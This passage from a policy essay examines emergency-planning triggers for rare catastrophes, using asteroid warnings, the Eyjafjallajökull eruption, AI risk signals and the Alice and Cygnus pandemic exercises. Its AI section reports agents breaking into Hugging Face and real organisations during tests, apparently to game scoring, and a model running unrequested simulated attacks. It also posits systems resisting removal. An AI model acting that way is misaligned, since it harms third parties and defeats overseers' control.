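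If the calculations are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that just reach the 1% threshold will miss. That many false alarms is acceptable because the first step is only a warning, which takes few resources. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) treated the alert for that asteroid as a useful test of the notification process.

Governments had nearly eight years of warning, but for more than three of them, from April 2025 to June 2028, the asteroid would be too faint to observe from Earth. Only four and a half years would then remain. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on finding the asteroid in old telescope images, says that would be too late to prepare a mission to redirect it. The paper considered a possible impact on the Moon rather than Earth, but the date was the same. In a 2014 exercise by NASA and FEMA, about seven years of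 warning was enough for a simulated deflection.

If the estimate had stayed at 3%, space agencies would probably have had to start work on a mission in 2025, knowing that it would almost certainly not be needed. Governments planning an evacuation could have waited until 2028. A warning could therefore come early enough for one response but too late for another, so officials have to apply the test to each response separately.

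Monitors can sometimes gain time by making extra observations. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see the asteroid. The telescope did see it, so they could rule out the remaining 4% chance of a Moon impact without waiting another two years, as they had expected to.

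The system is weakest after a warning has been issued. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) shows that the plan for responding to a credible threat was still a draft seven years after the group settled the thresholds. The threshold for planning on the ground also doesn't specify who must plan, which leaves that decision to each government.

### The Eyjafjallajökull eruption

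British officials had no trigger for volcanic ash, and they began planning for it only after it grounded flights. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, authorities closed 300 airports in 12 European countries. The closures affected 7 million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion, according to the House of Lords committee. Neither the 2008 nor the 2010 register had mentioned volcanoes.

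It is unclear whether officials had overlooked the risk or dropped it. Sir John Beddington, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland". But Research Professional News' *Concerns over lack of transparency in UK science advice during emergencies* reports an earlier finding by MPs that the government had removed air-travel disruption from natural disasters from its assessment in 2009, despite objections from earth scientists. CSaP, a science policy centre at Cambridge, says the item removed was volcanic ash. If that is right, officials dropped the risk about a year before the eruption without setting any signal for when to reconsider it.

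After the eruption, officials prepared for more than a repeat of it. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition* (2012) lists two new volcanic risks, an ash-rich eruption and a gas-rich one. The gas-rich risk was modelled on the Laki eruption of 1783–84, which spread poisonous smog across Europe and caused famine and thousands of deaths. The government called a gas-rich eruption one of the highest-priority risks, according to the Associated Press's *Solar storms join floods, terrorism as risks to UK* (2012).

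REF's *UK Government instigates contingency planning based on evidence of potential fatalities*, a case study of research at the University of Leeds, reports that eruptions like Laki happen once every 200 to 500 years. That is roughly a 1–2.5% chance over five years. The 2010 eruption hardly changed that estimate, but it made officials pay attention.

A survivable disaster can be a useful trigger if it leads a government to plan for a worse one. But a government that plans only after disasters will be unprepared for the first one, and after a catastrophe that could end civilisation, there may be nobody left to update the risk register. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, noted that severe space weather was the only recent addition to the register that officials had made before a disaster prompted it.

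### Which signals exist for AI

Officials can track AI progress in several ways, but none gives a probability of catastrophe the way an asteroid's orbit gives a probability of impact.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives this "time horizon" as 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In spring 2026, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

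METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A government that set its trigger at 40 hours therefore couldn't tell whether a system had reached it. Errors below 16 hours are less serious. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is less than six weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks these trends. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4.2 months when METR requires them to succeed 80% of the time. If that trend continued and the government needed 18 months to give someone the legal power to disconnect a data centre, AI systems could complete tasks about 20 times as long by the time the power was in place.

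A system with a long time horizon can carry out a long series of steps, which it might need to do to evade human control, but it wouldn't necessarily try. AISI has also run tests that bear more directly on whether a system would try. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the system completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

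That increase is more worrying than a longer time horizon because it concerns what a system does without being asked. But the attack took place in a simulation without the usual safeguards, so nobody can infer the chance of real damage, let alone catastrophe, from the 29.2% figure.

AI companies set their own danger thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first "High" cyber risk in February 2026, as a precaution, and rated GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" one on 1 September. The seven months between the two ratings give some idea of how quickly a risk can grow. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the second rating, with restrictions on its cyber abilities. Crossing the threshold changed how the company released the system, but it didn't require any government to prepare for an emergency.

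Governments would struggle to draw a common threshold from the research. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's offensive or defensive cyber capabilities. It offers policymakers 16 options, including more testing and human approval for important actions, but none is a trigger for emergency planning.

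Real incidents are the most direct evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, when they were supposed to be taking an isolated cybersecurity test. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

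These incidents show that AI agents can get into real systems without permission and that isolation can fail. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the damage was limited and people eventually regained control. Delays in identifying and disclosing such incidents also matter for planning. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the earliest of its tests. In a faster emergency, delays like these could use up all the warning time.

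No government appears to have committed publicly to begin emergency planning when any of these signals reaches a given level. American regulators and senators opened investigations, and in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. The channel resembles IAWN's notification system, but receiving a message doesn't oblige a government to plan. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places duties on AI developers but not on the people who would handle an emergency.

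### How far one incident should change an estimate

An official who hears about an incident like the one at Hugging Face has to decide how much to change an estimate that was already very low. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, is useful even with rough numbers.

Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 0.1% chance that loss of control over AI will cause a national catastrophe within five years. Then AI agents break into a company. The official thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing such an incident this year if a catastrophe is coming, and still a 30% chance if none is, because AI systems can misbehave without ever causing a disaster.

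Imagine a million possible futures that fit what the official knew before the incident:

| | Catastrophe within five years | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Futures with such an incident this year | 900 | 299,700 |

The incident has now happened, so only 300,600 of these futures remain possible. A catastrophe follows in 900 of them, or about 0.3%. The estimate has tripled because the incident was three times as likely in futures with a catastrophe as in futures without one.

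The new estimate is still low, but the increase could change the decision. The £20 million plan in the earlier example broke even at a probability of about 0.2% over five years. One incident would raise the official's estimate from just below that point to just above it.

To raise the estimate to 10%, the official would need evidence about 111 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if one was not. A break-in that causes limited damage is much weaker evidence than that. The official should also have been willing to lower the estimate if nothing had happened. With the same numbers, a year without an incident would have reduced it from 0.1% to about 0.014%.

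A second break-in would triple the estimate again, from 0.3% to about 0.9%, only if it provided independent evidence. If both break-ins had the same cause, such as a badly configured test, the second might be only 1.2 times as likely in the catastrophic case as otherwise, and the estimate would rise to about 0.36%.

The details of an incident determine how strong the evidence is. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Systems that pose no threat to the country could plausibly do that, which is a reason to update less. But hundreds of agents cooperated when they were supposed to be isolated, and that is a reason to update more. People could disagree about the size of the update, but they would see where they disagreed if they wrote down both probabilities.

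### Objections to fixed triggers

People can move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A finance ministry might also be tempted to raise a threshold that was about to cost it money. Some changes are justified, though, since METR will need harder tasks to measure longer horizons. A government could allow changes but require officials to publish the reason and keep reporting results against the old threshold for a year.

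False alarms are a more serious problem, because officials who have responded to several may ignore the next one. IAWN handled this well in its first warning about 2024 YR4 by saying that the impact probability might rise to a few tens of percent but would more likely fall below 1%. The all-clear therefore looked like a normal result rather than a mistake. Governments can also overreact when they have no triggers. The Lords committee thought the 2010 airspace closures showed how poor preparation could lead to an excessive response.

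The hardest objection for AI is that more capable systems don't necessarily make disaster more likely. If safeguards improved faster than capabilities, the risk would fall. This is a good reason not to turn a time horizon into a likelihood score. But a trigger can simply require officials to reassess the risk, and for that they need only evidence that their last assessment is out of date.

The following triggers are invented, but they show how a government could apply the asteroid approach to AI:

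| Signal | Who has to act | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests show that a system can keep running after its operator tries to remove it | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Send the Cabinet Office an updated scenario and start drafting powers to disconnect machines | One month |
| AI agents break into a real organisation without authorisation | Cabinet Office | Reassess the likelihood and publish a decision on whether to plan | Two months |
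| An AI system resists removal from an essential service | Both | Begin the emergency response and activate the powers to disconnect machines | Immediately |

The Hugging Face attack would have met the condition in the second row. The Cabinet Office would have had to publish its decision by 20 September, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. The last signal would come during the emergency, too late to pass a law, so work on legal powers has to start at the first signal.

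## Checking whether the planning decision was sound

A department that decides against a specific plan for a very unlikely catastrophe will nearly always seem to have been right, even if the decision was reckless, because the catastrophe probably won't happen. To judge the decision fairly, a reviewer has to examine how officials made it and whether they kept the promises that came with it.

### Why the outcome is poor evidence

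In the earlier example, one group of experts put the annual chance of a hazard at 1 in 1,000 and another put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of ten years without the event is 99% if the first group is right and 99.99% if the second is. A decade without the event is therefore almost no evidence of which group is right. It would take about 3,000 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by a factor of 20.

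If the catastrophe does happen, that is much stronger evidence about its probability, but it still doesn't prove the decision was wrong. The £20 million plan in the earlier example was worth its cost only if the annual chance was at least 1 in 2,500. An official with good evidence that the chance was 1 in 10,000 would have been right to refuse it, even if the catastrophe came the following year.

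Outcomes are more useful when a reviewer looks at many hazards together. If 40 hazards each have a 5–25% chance of happening within five years, between 2 and 10 of them should happen on average. If 20 did, officials would have good reason to distrust their method of estimating likelihood. But a good record on storms and cyber attacks is only weak evidence that the method works for events a thousand times rarer.

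A good reputation is also weak evidence that a planning decision was sound. The House of Lords committee said that before Covid-19, Britain's approach to risk was regarded as rigorous and praised by other countries. In December 2021, during the pandemic, the committee concluded that the system was deficient and too inflexible.

### What a reviewer can check instead

The most useful evidence is a dated note in which officials explain why they decided against a plan. Without one, people have to reconstruct the reasons later, when they already know what happened. Officials should also write down how uncertain they were and what would have changed their minds. A reviewer can do very little with "very unlikely", but can test a statement such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000 a year, and we would plan above 1 in 2,500".

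Someone also has to be responsible for the decision, and it should be the holder of a particular post, so that the duty passes on when the official changes jobs. That person needs a set date for reviewing the decision, even if the department has set triggers, because a hazard can change in a way that no trigger covers. A ten-year gap between reviews might be reasonable for a volcano but far too long for AI.

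Independent challenge is harder to check, because a department can invite critics and then ignore them. The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government* (2026) concluded that most of the recent progress had been in tools, frameworks and processes, and that government bodies varied widely in how far they used these to make decisions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Watchdog Urges Government to Embed Risk Management into Decision Making* (2026), 58% of the risk professionals the auditors polled said that colleagues usually brought them in too late to shape decisions. The auditors also found little evidence that these specialists' advice had changed major decisions. A reviewer should therefore ask for an example of a decision that changed after someone objected to it.

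Finally, a department can test its assumptions by running an exercise in which people act out or discuss an imaginary emergency. The exercise is useful only if somebody then corrects the faults it exposes.

### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, ran Exercise Alice, in which participants discussed how the health system would handle a large outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease. They raised problems with protective equipment and contact tracing, and asked for work on whether contacts of infected people should go into quarantine or isolate themselves. They also wanted a briefing on South Korea's response to its 2015 MERS outbreak, including the screening of travellers.

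British officials faced all of these problems four years later. Yet the exercise didn't lead them to change the planning scenario, and the 2017 register still put deaths from emerging diseases at up to 100. The report on Exercise Alice became public only in October 2021, after a freedom of information request.

In Exercise Cygnus, which was much larger, about 950 people from government departments, the health service and local forums spent three days in October 2016 responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. They listed 22 detailed lessons, including the need to work out how social care could expand.

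The government acted on some of the lessons. It set up a board to improve readiness for pandemic influenza, and officials drafted emergency legislation that later helped them write the Coronavirus Act 2020. But much of the work stopped when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020.

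Completing all 22 would not have prepared Britain fully for Covid-19. Cygnus began several weeks into an influenza pandemic, when the disease was already widespread, so participants had little reason to ask how to keep a disease from reaching that point. An exercise can miss problems that its scenario leaves out. Alice dealt with a disease more like Covid-19, but it was a discussion of an outbreak still small enough to trace.

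The two exercises still found serious faults more than three years before the pandemic, and no outside body had the job of making sure that anyone fixed them. Secrecy made this problem worse, because MPs and local responders who might have pressed for changes couldn't see what the Cygnus report recommended until the government published it in October 2020. The Lords committee thought the government defaulted to secrecy too readily.

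### What the National Audit Office found in 2021

The National Audit Office examined the preparations more widely in *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic*, published in November 2021. It found that the government had plans for influenza but no detailed plans for many of the measures it ended up taking, such as shielding people especially vulnerable to the disease, supporting jobs and coping with school closures. It also found that the government had not fully acted on warnings from earlier exercises.

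Staffing was part of the explanation. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time staff to prepare for a no-deal departure from the European Union. The auditors accepted that this work had improved crisis skills in some departments, but it left fewer people to plan for anything else.

The government had never explicitly agreed how much risk it was willing to accept from an event like Covid-19. This is the most important finding for judging a planning decision, because without such a limit a reviewer can say that preparations were poor but not whether they fell short of what ministers had chosen. Ministers can also claim afterwards that whatever level of preparation they had was the one they intended.

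Setting a limit doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that only 47% of those polled for the 2026 audit said their organisation's stated limits informed decisions. In June 2026 most departments reported that more than half of their main risks exceeded the limits they had set. Many of these are everyday risks such as old computer systems, so the figures don't measure preparation for catastrophes. But one of the auditors' examples resembles Cygnus: the British Library had identified the danger of giving more outside companies access to its systems, and attackers got in before it had made the changes it planned.

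### The proposals for an independent check

In 2021 the Lords committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would operate outside the departments, analyse how well prepared the country was, set standards and audit the results. A permanent council of experts would challenge its work. The office would also keep a digital library of lessons from every major exercise and emergency, open to officials, local responders, the devolved administrations and members of Parliament. If that library had existed in 2017, many more people would have known about the Alice and Cygnus exercises.

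The Cabinet Office replied in March 2022 that it agreed with the principle of stronger accountability and was already working on it within existing structures. It promised to consider the office and the Chief Risk Officer further after two other reviews, including the Covid-19 Inquiry.

Ministers decided against the office without waiting for the Inquiry. In January 2023, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a Cabinet Office minister, told the Lords that the government had chosen not to create a new body (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). She offered an annual statement to Parliament on risk and resilience. When Lord Berkeley asked for independent monitoring of progress, she said she would "reflect further on the best way of satisfying him".

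The Inquiry then made a similar recommendation in July 2024. It called for an independent body, established by law, like the Climate Change Committee, to advise governments across the UK on whole-system emergencies and assess how well those governments had prepared. Such emergencies affect nearly every part of society at once.

In 2025 the UK Government accepted that it needed more independent scrutiny but did not accept that it needed a new statutory body. It promised expert panels instead, each with a chair from outside government. The panels would read plans, interview officials and recommend improvements, and the government would publish their conclusions and what it had done in response. It planned a pilot for late 2025 and said the panels would start work in April 2026.

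The published response is an improvement on the arrangement with university centres, which nobody had to answer. But the Cabinet Office instructs its own training body, the UK Resilience Academy, to convene the panels, so the department under review helps organise the review. The panels will also consider only whole-system risks in the classified NSRA, so they will not examine whether officials were right to leave a catastrophe out of it.

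### Would an auditor weaken accountability?

The Cabinet Office's main concern in 2022 was that a new body might unintentionally reduce "the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". This could happen. If an outside office approved a pandemic plan that then failed, the health minister could blame the office. Officials might also put less thought into a plan if they expected someone else to find the mistakes.

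The auditor should have the power to inspect and publish its findings, while the minister keeps control of the decision and the budget. The National Audit Office already audits departments' accounts, and departments are still held responsible for their spending. Public warnings also make ministers easier to hold to account, because a minister who has read and rejected one cannot claim that nobody mentioned the problem.

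The concern applies more strongly to the Lords committee's wish for the office to set standards as well. A department that met a badly chosen standard could reasonably say it had done what the office asked. Parliament could reduce this problem by having the Cabinet Office set the standards and an outside body check the results.

The concern that an auditor would weaken a department's accountability hardly applies to catastrophes that nobody plans for, because a hazard outside the NSRA may have no lead department to hold accountable.

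Neville-Rolfe also argued in 2023 that the existing parliamentary committees were the most effective way to hold departments to account. Such committees can embarrass a minister, but the Lords appointed the 2021 committee for a single inquiry, so it couldn't check each year whether anything had changed.

### What was in place by late 2026

Ministers gave the annual resilience statement in July 2025 and again in July 2026. It gives MPs and peers a regular chance to ask questions, but the minister is reporting on the government's own work and chooses what to include.

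Exercises have become more frequent and less secret. The government ran Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise, in autumn 2025 and planned to hold one large national exercise a year from 2026 to 2030. It has promised to publish the lessons, normally within 12 months, unless there is a good reason not to, whereas the public waited about four years for the Cygnus report.

The Cabinet Office says it is preparing for a home defence exercise in 2027 that will be the largest in recent history, according to London Business News' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'*. The exercise could expose weaknesses in food supply and communications that would matter in many catastrophes. However, the promise to publish has an exception for national security, which is most likely to apply to exercises of this kind.

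Departments are still not required to act on the lessons. The government's advice, the UK Resilience Academy's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* (2024), is neither statutory nor mandatory. In July 2025, officials were still testing options for a national online collection of exercise findings, more than three years after the Lords committee asked for a library.

On 26 November 2026 the government published the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), almost 11 months later than promised. It gives departments a common baseline for each stage of preparing for an emergency and is meant to be a consistent basis for "self-assessment and assurance". An outside auditor could use the same baseline, but a department that assesses itself has a reason to rate itself generously.

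A second Lords inquiry, into national resilience, ended the same month. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November, called the government complacent and the country underprepared. It recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a Chief Resilience Officer to support that minister, and an annual statement by the Prime Minister. The committee also wanted companies and public bodies to have a legal duty to run regular stress tests. According to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), it asked for a single national strategy with measurable objectives as well.

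Measurable objectives would help a reviewer most, because the reviewer could check whether ministers had met them. The Chief Resilience Officer might get lessons carried out faster, but would work for the minister and so couldn't provide the independent audit the 2021 committee wanted. The government said it was reviewing the recommendations.

### A worked review

The following case is invented, apart from the two eruption frequencies and the figure for food retailers. In March 2023 the environment department considered a volcanic eruption large enough to damage harvests worldwide. Officials put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year and the loss to Britain at £1 trillion. A plan for buying and rationing food would cost £2 million a year and reduce the loss by 5%, or £50 billion. The plan's average benefit would be £500,000 a year, a quarter of its cost, so officials decided to rely on existing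 food supply arrangements.

An auditor reviews the decision in late 2026. No eruption has happened, and the auditor ignores that.

| The auditor's question | The department's answer | Answers that would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Which event did you decide not to plan for? | "An eruption that damages harvests worldwide" | A description that covers events of very different sizes |
| Why did you decide against a plan? | The calculation above, dated March 2023 | Reasons written after the audit began, or "it isn't in the NSRA" |
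| How uncertain were you, and what would have changed your mind? | "1 in 100,000 a year" | A single figure with no range or break-even point |
| What will the country rely on? | "Existing arrangements with supermarkets" | A capability with no stated size or duration |
| Who owns the decision? | The head of food security | Nobody, a whole committee, or a post that no longer exists |
| When will you reconsider it? | March 2028, or after any very large eruption | "We keep it under review" |
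| Who tried to prove you wrong? | Two volcanologists, whose comments are on file | Only people who helped make the decision, or critics who got no reply |
| What did you test, and what changed? | One discussion exercise with five actions, all "complete" | No exercise, or actions that changed nothing |

The department passes on its reasons, its owner and its review date. It fails the other five questions.

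The most serious mistake is in the first answer. The figure of 1 in 100,000 a year is for an eruption that could stop food production worldwide, but the description also covers smaller ones. Boyd and Wilson put the chance of an eruption on the scale of Mount Tambora's at 1 in 625 a year, and crops failed in Europe and North America the year after Tambora erupted. Suppose another such eruption would cost Britain £50 billion and the plan would again save 5%, or £2.5 billion. The average benefit would be £4 million a year, twice what the plan costs. Officials rejected a worthwhile plan because they applied the probability of the largest eruptions to smaller ones.

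The estimate for the largest eruptions is also less conclusive than it looks. A plan that costs £2 million a year and would save £50 billion in an eruption breaks even if the annual chance of one is 1 in 25,000, which is only four times the department's figure. The 2021 committee found that likelihood estimates were commonly uncertain by a factor of ten, which could reverse the decision. Officials would probably have noticed this if they had written down the break-even point.

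One of the volcanologists had pointed out the confusion between the two sizes of eruption. Officials filed the comment and didn't reply, so the challenge was independent but had no effect.

The answer about supermarkets fails because nobody worked out how long the food would last. Nine retailers sell about 94.5% of the food bought in British supermarkets, according to the National Resilience Committee, so it is easy to make arrangements with them. But they all buy from the same world market and could run short together after a global harvest failure. In its advice to the committee, the Hazards Forum (2026), a British safety organisation, recommended planning for consequences. That would mean asking how many weeks the country could feed itself if imports halved.

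Participants in the department's exercise had asked the same question. Officials marked the action complete when they commissioned a study, but they never received it. The auditor should count an action as complete only when the department can show what has changed, for example that it now has a figure in weeks and has decided whether that is enough.

The auditor should publish the five failures and require the department to decide again within three months. It shouldn't order the department to write the plan, because that would move the decision to someone who doesn't have to carry it out. If officials then found that Britain could get through a Tambora-sized eruption by diverting grain from animal feed, and that a plan would add little in a larger one, they could decide against a plan again and still pass the audit.
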